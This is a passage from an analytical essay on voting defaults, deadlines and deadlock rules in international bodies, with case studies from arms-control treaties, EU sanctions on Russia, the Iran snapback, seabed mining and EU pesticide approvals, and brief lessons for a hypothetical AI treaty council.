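The table scales the imagined council's split (nine for, seven against, five silent) to each of the two real councils, assuming that neither the accuser nor the accused is a member.

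| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| For, against and silent | 17, 14 and 10 | 22, 17 and 12 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the opponents are 17 votes short and would have to win over all ten silent members and seven supporters. Under the test ban treaty, the supporters are eight votes short and could get those votes from the 12 silent members if they had time to persuade them.

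If every member votes, an inspection request under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead with the support of 11 of 41 members, or 27 per cent. Under the test ban treaty, a request needs 30 of 51, or 59 per cent. A request with support between those two percentages would lead to an inspection under the convention but not under the test ban treaty.

### How the test ban treaty changes its default midway

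Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council approving an inspection. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. The treaty sets separate rules for later decisions.

| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed for the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the inspection | It does not begin | 30 |
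| Continue after the progress report | It continues | 26 |
| Drill for radioactive samples | No drilling | 26 |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days, by up to 70 more | It ends | 26 |
| End early, on the inspectors' recommendation | It ends | 34 |

So the 22 supporters in the example could not start an inspection, but they could keep one going, because the 17 opponents would need votes from nine of the 12 silent members to stop it.

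This reversal matters when some of the members that approved the inspection change their minds, perhaps because the inspected state has spent three weeks putting pressure on them. An inspection needs at least 30 votes to begin, so if all the members that approved it still want it, it would continue under either default. Suppose that exactly 30 members voted to begin. If continuing also took 30 votes, the inspected state would need to persuade just one of them to abstain. Under the actual rule, even if the other 21 members all vote to stop, five of the original 30 must also vote to stop, rather than just abstain.

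### Why starting is harder than continuing

*Article IV*, the US government's commentary on the test ban treaty's verification rules, traces the 30-vote threshold to a long dispute over how the council should approve inspections. Some states wanted a "red-light" procedure, in which every inspection would go ahead unless the council voted against it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Others wanted a "green-light" procedure, in which the council would first have to vote in favour, and some of these states asked for a two-thirds majority. In a council of 51, a bare majority is 26 votes and two-thirds is 34, so 30 is halfway between them. According to the commentary, this compromise allowed states to conclude the treaty.

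The test ban treaty uses the green-light rule for starting an inspection and the red-light rule for continuing it, so each side got part of what it wanted. This may have helped both sides accept the text, but the order also has practical reasons. At the start, the council has an accusation, some monitoring data and any defence the accused state has offered. By the time of the progress report, it also has findings from the organization's own inspectors, which members can more safely rely on than a rival government's claims.

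Some states also feared that others would use inspections to gather unrelated information. The treaty therefore requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods and limits what they may do in the first 25 days. The more intrusive phase then begins by default, which could still worry these states. The negotiators partly addressed this concern by requiring a separate vote for drilling.

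A more serious objection is that the high threshold applies when delay does the most harm. Some traces of an explosion soon disappear, and a late inspection can't recover them by staying longer. During the negotiations, some states wanted the Director-General to consult the accused state and prepare a technical evaluation before the council voted, while others feared that this would take too long. They agreed to hold the consultations and the council's deliberations at the same time. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

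The US commentary suggests that the accused state has an incentive to reply promptly, because the council might otherwise approve an inspection that a good explanation could have prevented. But if members abstain when they lack information, silence helps the accused state, as it helps the developer when a halt needs 14 votes.

A default that changes midway is therefore most useful when a wrongful start does serious harm, the first phase produces evidence that members trust, and the accused state can pressure members in the meantime. It is less suitable when the evidence will disappear before supporters can collect the votes they need.

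### Penalties for abusive requests

Both treaties forbid unfounded inspection requests. A government might otherwise demand an inspection to look inside a rival's military base or chemical plant, or simply to embarrass the rival. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews each inspection afterwards, including whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one. If it did, the council must examine whether that state should bear some of the cost.

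The test ban treaty allows heavier penalties. Its council can make the accuser pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and bar it from serving on the council for a time. The council can impose these penalties without going to the conference of all the parties. The treaty sets no special majority for this decision, so it would take the usual 34 votes, and no penalty applies if the vote falls short.

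The council considers penalties against the requesting state only if it rejected the request, or ended the inspection, because it found the request frivolous or abusive. A state whose honest request falls short with 29 votes should therefore not be penalized. But that state may be relying on intelligence it cannot show the other members, who may then find it hard to tell its request from one with no intelligence behind it.

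Oddly, the test ban treaty has the heavier penalties for abusive requests, even though requests are harder to win under it. An abusive request does more damage under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it succeeds unless 31 members vote to stop it within 12 hours. The convention relies more on limiting inspectors' access at the site. The inspected state may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and may offer other evidence of compliance instead of full access.

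### A procedure that nobody has used

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Mathews recalls, in another chapter of the book containing Asada's, that when negotiators were finishing the text in 1992, some people expected at least three or four requests a year at first. The test ban treaty is not in force, so its council has never had a request to consider, and nobody can compare the two defaults in practice.

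Asada sees deterrence as the main purpose of challenge inspections, because a state that may have to open any site at short notice will find it harder to hide a violation. Their disuse could therefore in theory be a sign of success, but deterrence cannot explain why governments that already suspected a violation did not request an inspection. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it, which Iran denied, but never requested an inspection.

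Syria is the clearest evidence that the voting rule was not the obstacle to inspection requests. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) describes a 2013 decision that required the OPCW to inspect any site a member state identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the inspection unwarranted or states settled the matter by consultation. The council could not stop an inspection. No state used this procedure either, although it was even easier for an accuser than the convention's default.

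By 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks in Syria, and doubts about whether the government had declared all its weapons. The Director-General set up one mission to investigate the attacks and another to examine the declaration, both with Syria's consent. Trapp, who advised the convention's negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, thinks that states feared the political risks of formally requesting a challenge inspection. They may also have worried that a botched inspection would discredit the procedure. After the attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people, Greengarden (2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

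Because the two missions were set up outside the formal procedure, they had no mandate negotiated among the member states and depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Trapp points out that this exposed them to accusations of political bias.

States also had milder options. The convention encourages them to consult first, and lets them ask the council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to reply. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden made such a request about Russia in March 2026. Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked for clarification from Sudan the year before. These requests are also accusations, but don't commit the accuser to an inspection that might find nothing.

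After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to help confirm which agent the attackers had used. It didn't even use the clarification procedure. Britain alluded in statements to an undeclared Russian weapons programme, but had not formally raised it at the OPCW as a violation by the time Trapp wrote.

A government may also doubt that requesting an inspection is worth the quarrel if it expects the council not to act on the findings. The convention's default gets inspectors into the country, but the council normally needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to act on what they find. In 2017, after a joint UN-OPCW investigation had blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks, the council received two opposing draft decisions and could not agree on a response.

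The evidence best supports a combination of political risk and easier alternatives as the explanation for the absence of formal challenges. Penalties are a poor explanation, because the convention's only specific penalty for abuse is financial, and governments such as the American and British ones could afford it. The habits of the OPCW may have mattered more. Trapp reports that its council decided essentially by consensus for its first 15 years, and that official documents at first seldom used the word "non-compliance". A formal challenge would have been a conspicuous break with custom, and more so with each year that passed without one.

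The test ban treaty's default might make governments even more reluctant to request inspections, since an accuser could reveal its intelligence, offend another state and then lose the vote. But if the vote succeeded, at least 30 members would share responsibility for the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser acts alone, and other members need only stay silent for the inspection to go ahead. Governments that dislike objecting alone at NATO may also dislike accusing alone. Some AI treaty drafts borrow the challenge inspection, and they will have the same problem if only a rival government can start one.

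## Deadlines that end a measure, restore one or state no consequence

An inspection under the test ban treaty ends after 60 days unless the council votes to extend it. Sanctions and peacekeeping missions often have a similar end date, set by a sunset clause. Members therefore have to consider regularly whether they still need the measure. Its supporters also have to win every renewal vote, because a single loss ends it.

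### The EU's six-monthly vote on Russia

The EU froze the assets of the Russian central bank in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 27 member states then had to agree every six months to prolong the freeze and the other sanctions on Russia, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish institute for European policy studies. When a measure has an end date and renewal requires unanimity, a single government can end a measure it has already accepted by refusing to renew it.

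Hungary repeatedly used the renewal deadline for EU sanctions on Russia to win concessions. In January 2025 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up a renewal until the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March the EU dropped several names from its blacklist before he agreed to prolong it. The EU renewed the sanctions both times. Orbán probably gained more from threatening to end them than he would have from ending them, because he could repeat the threat six months later.

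By then the EU was considering a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets, most of which are at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Ratopati's *EU bans transfer of Russian central bank assets back to Russia* reports that EU leaders failed in October 2025 to agree on a loan of €140 billion, with Belgium the main holdout. The assets would be worth little to a lender as collateral if a single government could release them within six months, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the concern that one veto at a renewal would force the EU to return them to Russia.

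### A freeze without a renewal vote

On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a second ban on moving the Russian central bank's assets, this time without an end date. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the bank's assets or reserves. Its legal basis is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population). NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) values the assets at $247 billion and reports that a "very clear majority" approved the plan.

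Under the old rule, one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. The new ban ends only if the Commission proposes ending it and a qualified majority then agrees. Thirteen states can therefore keep the ban in place, and so can any four whose combined population is more than 35 per cent of the EU's. Hungary needs at least 14 other governments to vote with it to release the money.

The ban is formally temporary. Under Article 6, it ends when Russia has ended the war, paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The regulation does not specify who decides whether Russia has met these conditions. Under the same article, the Council must amend the regulation to wind down the ban, on a proposal from the Commission. If the Commission makes no proposal, the ban presumably continues. The Commission must review the regulation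 by 31 December 2026 and every 12 months after that, but the review ends in a report rather than a vote.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU had the power to do this. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure exceeds what Article 122 allows because it is foreign policy, for which the EU treaties normally require unanimity. The regulation's preamble gives the economic justification that Russia would use the money to prolong the war and pay for sabotage and other hostile acts in Europe, both of which would hurt an economy already damaged by the war. That reasoning is plausible, but it would also cover many other foreign policy decisions. A ban aimed at another country's reserves is very different from the other uses of Article 122 that SIEPS compares, such as the loan schemes for member states during the euro crisis and the pandemic.

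Orbán promised to do everything in his power "to restore a lawful order", and the Russian central bank announced a lawsuit against Euroclear in Moscow. Article 4 of the regulation forbids anyone in the EU to enforce a judgment that Russia wins over the ban. But if the EU's own courts annulled the regulation, the assets would again depend on the older sanctions, whose renewal any one government could block. According to the blog, the frozen assets are security for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine that EU leaders agreed on later that December, so this legal weakness endangers the loan too.

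### How the Iran snapback works

Governments had the opposite worry about Iran. They were willing to lift UN sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme, but feared that Russia or China would veto restoring them if Iran cheated. The 2015 nuclear deal therefore included a snapback, under which the sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. The Council, including Russia and China, unanimously adopted this mechanism in resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

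The procedure has four steps.

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on it within 30 days of the notification. Like any resolution of substance, it needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto.
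4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

A veto, which normally prevents the Council from imposing sanctions, restores them here because the draft resolution would keep them lifted. Britain or France, acting alone, could in principle bring back the sanctions by making the complaint and then vetoing the draft.

The snapback was to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, so a government that wanted to use it had to complain at least 30 days earlier.

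### The votes of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025 that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and had restricted the work of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors. *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work, describes these grounds. The three countries offered to extend the resolution for a time if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

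Iran faced most of the pressure to make concessions because the default would hurt it. On 9 September it signed an agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections. But the agreement contained no dates, and nobody could have verified Iran's compliance before the 30 days ran out.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. The Council voted on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

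The default still decided the outcome. If restoring the sanctions had required an ordinary resolution and the nine had voted for it, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

Russia and China had a second draft ready, which would have extended resolution 2231 by six months. Russia had circulated the first version of it on 24 August, four days before the complaint. That version would have barred the Council from any substantive discussion of the deal during the extension, which several members thought would make a snapback impossible. The sponsors removed that clause, but the text still required nothing from Iran in return for the extra time. It failed on 26 September by the same four votes to nine, with the same two abstentions, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records.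 The 30 days ended on 27 September.

### Two automatic rules with opposite results

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". He and his Chinese and Iranian colleagues denied that anyone had validly started the procedure, though they did not dispute how it works. In a letter of 2 September, their governments had called the complaint "null and void" because the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not first exhausted the deal's other remedies.

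Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that *believes* another has seriously failed to perform. The wording supports Britain. Russia's argument relies on an idea outside the text, that a party which breaks an agreement loses the right to enforce it. Lawyers take that idea seriously, but the resolution doesn't require a participant to have kept the agreement itself before complaining. It also names nobody to decide whether a complaint is valid.

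In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years before, tried to start the same procedure. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain, France and Germany, objected that it was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action, and the UN did not restore the sanctions, although Washington declared them back in force. The American claim was weaker in law than the European one, but no court ruled on either. In practice the other members and UN officials decided whether each complaint took effect, by accepting or ignoring it.

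The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions on Iran to have been back in force since 27 September 2025 and has put the sanctions list back online.

Russia and China also rely on a default that takes effect without a vote. If the snapback never happened, resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended permanently.

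### Enforcing the Iran sanctions in 2026

The sanctions returned without anyone's consent, but the bodies that enforce them could not work until the Council's members agreed. The 1737 Committee, made up of all 15 members, is supposed to oversee the sanctions. It needs a chair, and the members choose the chairs of all their committees by agreement. By mid-September 2026 they had not agreed on any chairs for the year. At a March meeting described in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, Pakistan complained that the dispute over this committee was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the others, and suggested separating the two questions.

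The supporters of the sanctions could still hold meetings, because the veto doesn't apply to votes on procedure. In March and again in June, Russia and China objected to the agenda and lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions. They were more successful where the Council needed consensus. Russia's representative said in the March meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, that his country and China had blocked the Council's work programme for that month and an agreement on the committee's report.

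A panel of independent experts was also supposed to monitor violations. Its mandate began when the sanctions returned, but it never had any members because the Council must appoint them by consensus. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), diplomats said Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates the Secretariat proposed in April.

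The panel, unlike the committee, had a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out. That term ran until 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On 17 September, 11 members voted to extend it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the veto ended the mandate for independent monitoring.

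The designers of the snapback had protected the sanctions against a veto, but not the panel that would report on them. The sanctions have no end date, so removing them would take a Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. The panel lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so a Russian or Chinese veto was enough to end it.

In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office insists that the sanctions are unaffected and bind every UN member, but concedes that losing the panel makes the Council's work harder. Governments can still comply without a panel, but those that want to trade with Iran have less to fear. Independent experts would have investigated claims such as the American ambassador Mike Waltz's accusation on 1 October that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in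 late 2025.

Waltz also announced that the United States would seek an independent panel of several countries to monitor the sanctions (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The panel would not need Russian or Chinese consent, but governments that reject the snapback would have no reason to let it in or accept its reports. Liberia had suggested a milder solution in June, asking the Council to have UN staff report on the sanctions for the time being. The IAEA still reports on Iran's nuclear programme, but said in July that it could no longer fully monitor the programme.

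### The clear deadline for seabed mining

The International Seabed Authority, created by the Law of the Sea Convention, regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. A 1994 agreement that revised the Authority's rules contains two deadlines for mining plans, and only one has a clear consequence.

The clear deadline applies after the Legal and Technical Commission, the International Seabed Authority's expert body, recommends approving a plan. The Authority's Council of 36 states then normally has 60 days to decide, although it can set a longer period. If the Council takes no decision in that time, the plan counts as approved.

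The Council can reject a recommended plan only if two-thirds of the members present and voting agree, including a majority in each of four groups of states, called chambers. Three of the chambers have only four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters of the minerals. Two members of one of these chambers can therefore block a rejection that the other 34 Council members support, because two votes out of four are not a majority.

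This default is much stronger than the ordinary reverse vote in the imagined AI council, where it took eight of 21 members to keep a halt in force. But it applies only if the commission recommends approval. If the commission recommends rejection or makes no recommendation, the plan's supporters have to win the Council's approval under its usual rules. Opponents of mining therefore have far more to gain from persuading the commission than from persuading the Council.

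### Nauru and the two-year rule

The second deadline concerns the regulations for commercial mining, which the Authority had not written when companies began preparing to mine. If a state's company intends to apply for a mining plan, the state can ask the Council to finish the regulations, and the Council must do so within two years. Nauru, a Pacific island state, made this request in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two years ended on 9 July 2023, before the regulations were ready.

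If an application is pending in that case, the agreement provides that the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" it. The Council may base its decision on any rules it has adopted provisionally, or on the general norms of the convention and the agreement.

Governments read this sentence in at least two ways. On one reading, "shall" governs both verbs, so the Council must consider the plan and then approve it. Otherwise a state could not use the rule to get past a Council that never finishes its work, which seems to be why the negotiators included it. On the other reading, a duty to "consider" a plan leaves the Council free to refuse it. Supporters of this view add that the general norms include a duty to protect the marine environment, and that the Council cannot approve a plan that falls short of those norms.

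The second reading fits the word "consider" better, but it leaves "approve" with little meaning. The sentence also leaves unclear whether provisional approval would let a company start digging or merely reserve its place, and it doesn't mention the Legal and Technical Commission. If the commission has to examine the application first and recommends it, the 60-day deadline might begin. A plan that reached the Council through this unclear rule could then be approved under the 60-day rule.

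Nothing happened on 10 July 2023, because the rule required a pending application and nobody had filed one. Later that month the Council agreed to aim to adopt the regulations in 2025, again without specifying what would follow if it missed that date. It also postponed the disagreement about the missed deadline, deciding that if an application arrived before the regulations were adopted, members would first discuss what the two-year rule meant.

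They had not met that deadline either by the Council's session of July 2025. The Metals Company had already stopped waiting and, in April 2025, applied to the United States for permission to mine in international waters under an American law of 1980. The United States is not a party to the Law of the Sea Convention and does not accept that the Authority's approval is necessary. The two-year rule sped up the negotiations but did not give the company an answer it could rely on, and the company turned to the United States, which offered one.

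### The missed dates for destroying chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their stockpiles within ten years of its entry into force, by 29 April 2007. A state could ask for more time, but the convention's annex on verification rules out any extension beyond 29 April 2012, 15 years after entry into force. The convention attaches no specific consequence to missing that final date.

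*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) describes what members did when they saw that some states would be late. Albania had set a small precedent in 2007, when it told the Executive Council two days before its deadline that it could not finish. It never asked for an extension and finished that July. The next failures were much larger. Russia and the United States had both received extensions to the final date, but at the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed 60 per cent of its roughly 40,000 tons and the United States 90 per cent of its 28,000. Libya was also late, after a breakdown at its disposal plant, UN sanctions that kept out spare parts, and a civil war.

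Members could not easily move the date. The convention's quick procedure for technical changes, which resembles the two-way default in the test ban treaty, doesn't cover the main articles, one of which contains the duty to destroy the weapons on time. Amending an article requires a special conference at which no state votes against the change, followed by ratifications. Members could instead have treated the delay as formal non-compliance, for which the convention allows them to suspend a state's rights. The Executive Council did not consider this viable, and members seem unlikely to have suspended the rights of the United States and Russia, which had already destroyed more chemical weapons than anyone else.

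On 1 December 2011 the annual conference of the parties decided, by 101 votes to one, that the late states were to finish as soon as possible, submit plans with completion dates, report regularly and accept visits to their destruction sites. The conference used its general power to decide on any matter within the convention's scope. It did not extend the deadline or formally find any state in violation.

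Iran cast the only vote against. It wanted the conference to recognize the delay as non-compliance, report it to the UN, set a short and definite new deadline, and hold a special meeting to review progress. Iran had the stronger legal argument, since the convention forbade the delay that the conference was tolerating. But its proposal could have turned the delay into a confrontation with states that were already destroying their stockpiles, as everyone wanted. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, more than 11 years late.

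### When an automatic default fails

| Deadline | What the text provides | Who has to carry it out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on moving Russian central bank assets | It continues without a renewal vote | Banks and depositories in the EU | The assets stay in the EU |
| Iran snapback | Sanctions return after 30 days | Every UN member, a committee and an expert panel | Russia and China deny that the sanctions exist, and the panel never met |
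| Recommended seabed mining plan | Approval, normally after 60 days | The Seabed Authority | Untested on commercial mining as of July 2025 |
| Nauru's two-year rule | The Council "shall" consider and provisionally approve a pending plan | The Council that missed the deadline | No plan was pending, and members still disagree about the rule |
| Destruction of chemical weapons by April 2012 | No automatic consequence | The states that were late | Destruction finished in 2023 under an improvised arrangement |

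The Iran text is the clearest in the table, but its result is among the most disputed. The destruction of the chemical weapons went better without a default, because Russia and the United States accepted that they were late and kept working. A default can settle what the law requires when members disagree, but it can't make the dissenting members cooperate, and the Iran sanctions need a good deal of cooperation from two dissenters that are permanent members of the Security Council.

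The EU's ban doesn't depend on Hungary's cooperation. Euroclear is in Belgium and must obey EU law, so the assets stay there regardless of Orbán's view of Article 122. If an AI agreement made training stop by default, the result would likewise depend on where the computers were. The halt would be far easier to enforce in a state that accepted it than in one that denied it had begun.

A process is also harder to dispute when a fixed date triggers it than when an accusation does. Nobody disputed that 29 April 2012 had passed. A snapback, however, begins with one government's opinion of another's conduct, and the accused government and its allies can always respond that the accuser had no right to complain. A halt triggered by a rival's complaint that a system had crossed a capability threshold would invite the same response, because a suspected crossing is a matter of opinion until someone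 has tested the system.

Drafters could reduce this risk by naming an official who must confirm within a few days that a complaint meets the formal requirements, and by making that confirmation binding. They would also have to guard against vacancies like those at the WTO. Letting experts stay until their successors arrive would have helped little with Iran, since the panel had no experts to keep in 2025. The Iran agreement would have needed a list of experts that members had approved while they still agreed.

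## Passing a deadlocked decision to another body

When Belgium, France and Germany blocked NATO's planning for Turkey in 2003, the other allies took the question to a committee in which France had no seat. Some bodies' rules provide for such a transfer in advance, so that a deadlock sends the proposal to another decision-maker instead of approving or rejecting it. The rules must specify what triggers the transfer, who receives the question, what majority the receiver needs and what applies until it decides.

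### When an EU committee gives no opinion

EU laws leave many details to the European Commission, such as which pesticides farmers may use. The member states supervise the Commission through committees with one representative from each of the 27 states. A Commission official chairs the meetings but doesn't vote. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out an "examination procedure" for the more important measures. A committee needs a qualified majority (at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population) either to approve a draft or to reject it, so an abstention counts against both results. If the committee reaches neither majority, it has given "no opinion".

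After no opinion, the Commission may normally adopt the draft anyway. It may not do so yet if:

- the draft concerns taxation, financial services, the health or safety of people, animals or plants, or certain limits on imports known as multilateral safeguard measures
- the law behind the draft forbids adoption without an opinion, as the EU's 2015 law on novel foods does in its article on *Committee procedure* (2015)
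- a simple majority of all the committee's members, or 14 states, opposes it

In these cases the Commission can offer the committee an amended draft within two months, or take the draft to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee normally meets two to six weeks after the referral and must give its opinion within two months of it. Like the first committee, it consists of the member states and uses the same majority, though the states may send more senior people. If it gives no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft, except for safeguard measures, which still need a positive opinion.

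The health exception therefore delays the Commission's decision but leaves it with the power to decide. The rule about 14 opponents also does not apply on appeal. If 20 countries with 60 per cent of the population opposed a draft at that stage, they could not reject it, and the Commission could adopt it. In sensitive fields such as food safety, the regulation's preamble commits the Commission only to avoid going against a "predominant position" as far as possible.

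In some emergencies, the Commission can adopt a measure first and consult the appeal committee afterwards, to prevent serious disruption of farm markets or a risk to the EU's finances. The measure then stays in force unless a qualified majority rejects it, which makes this a reverse vote.

### The renewal of glyphosate in 2023

The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire on 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed to renew it for ten years. When the responsible committee voted on 13 October, 18 countries were in favour, Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg were against, and Germany, France, Belgium, Bulgaria, Malta and the Netherlands abstained, according to Nutrition Insight's *EU glyphosate reauthorization faces roadblock as key countries abstain from vote* (2023). Enough countries supported the proposal, but they did not represent enough of the EU's population for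 it to pass. The article says the 18 made up 55.03 per cent of member states, but 18 out of 27 is 67 per cent, so the figure must be their share of the population.

Because the draft concerned health, the Commission had to take it to the appeal committee, which voted on 16 November and also failed to approve or reject it. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Italy among the countries that abstained. Italy must have been one of the 18 supporters in October, so support had probably fallen. The Commission announced the same day that it would renew the approval for ten years, with conditions and restrictions.

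The old approval remained valid between the two votes, so farmers could keep using glyphosate. That approval had come from the same procedure. Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports that the member states had twice failed to agree on a one-year extension in 2022, and the Commission had granted it. The European Commission (2023) said that it was now "obliged to adopt a decision" before the expiry date. But under the regulation it "may" adopt its draft and does not have to, so it was free to choose a different decision.

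The Commission had little reason to compromise. It put the same text to both votes, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*, and France, with about 15 per cent of the EU's population, abstained although it wanted a seven-year renewal. If a seven-year draft had won France's vote in October and kept all 18 supporting states, it would have passed with the support of states holding about 70 per cent of the population. The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model takes the fallback as given, but the Commission could choose the fallback, so it got its ten years without the member states' approval.

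The appeal committee can still break a deadlock when governments are willing to change their votes. In 2017 the Commission proposed to renew glyphosate for only five years, and the first committee gave no opinion. On appeal, four countries that had abstained voted in favour, and the draft passed with the support of 18 states representing 65.71 per cent of the population (European Commission, 2017). Such a shift seems unusual on controversial subjects. In a proposal from the same year, the Commission reported that member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorizing a genetically modified food or feed, and that the appeal committee had produced the same result as the first committee every time.

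### Uniting for Peace

If the UN Security Council cannot settle a question, it may go to the General Assembly, which, unlike the Commission, can only recommend what states should do. The Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution on 3 November 1950, after the Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Council and vetoed draft resolutions on the Korean War. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force.

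If the Assembly is not already meeting, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours. Either nine members of the Council or a majority of all UN members (now 97 of 193) can request one. The Council's request is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto it. To pass a recommendation on peace and security, the Assembly needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

The Council used this route twice in 1956. It referred the Suez crisis to the Assembly despite opposing votes from Britain and France, and the Soviet intervention in Hungary despite an opposing vote from the Soviet Union. The Assembly called for foreign forces to withdraw in the Suez crisis and created the first UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France left Egypt under heavy American pressure. The Assembly also passed five resolutions on Hungary, but the Soviet troops stayed. It had the same powers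 in both cases, but the United States had far more influence over its allies than over Moscow.

United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) emphasizes that the resolution gave the Assembly no powers that it lacked under the UN Charter. The resolution did add a quick way to meet, which mattered more in the early decades, when the Assembly was in session for only about three months a year.

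Counts of how often states have used the resolution range from 11 to 13. The Assembly has held 11 emergency special sessions under it. The count is 12 with the India–Pakistan war of 1971, which the Council referred while the Assembly was already meeting, and 13 with Korea in 1951, when the Assembly used the resolution's wording but the Council had removed the question from its own agenda. Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013) treats the Korean case as a matter of definition. Of the 12 cases without Korea, the Council referred eight and the Assembly's members took up four themselves. The sessions on Palestine, which began in 1997, and Ukraine, which began in 2022, have never formally ended, so members can resume them without waiting for another veto. The Assembly resumed the Ukraine session in February 2026, as UNN's *UN General Assembly resumes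 emergency session on Russian aggression against Ukraine* (2026) reports.

Whether the UN General Assembly holds an emergency session after a deadlock in the Security Council has depended more on whether enough governments want one than on whether the Council's failure fits the wording of the Uniting for Peace resolution. In 1967 the Soviet Union obtained a session on the Six-Day War by 98 votes to three, although no permanent member had vetoed anything and a Soviet draft had simply failed to get nine votes in the Council. Nobody obtained a session over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 or the war in Syria, although the Assembly dealt with Syria under its ordinary powers.

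### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, even if no one requests it. The state that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly's president sends the Council a summary of the debate. The requirement to meet does not apply if an emergency special session is already dealing with the matter, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

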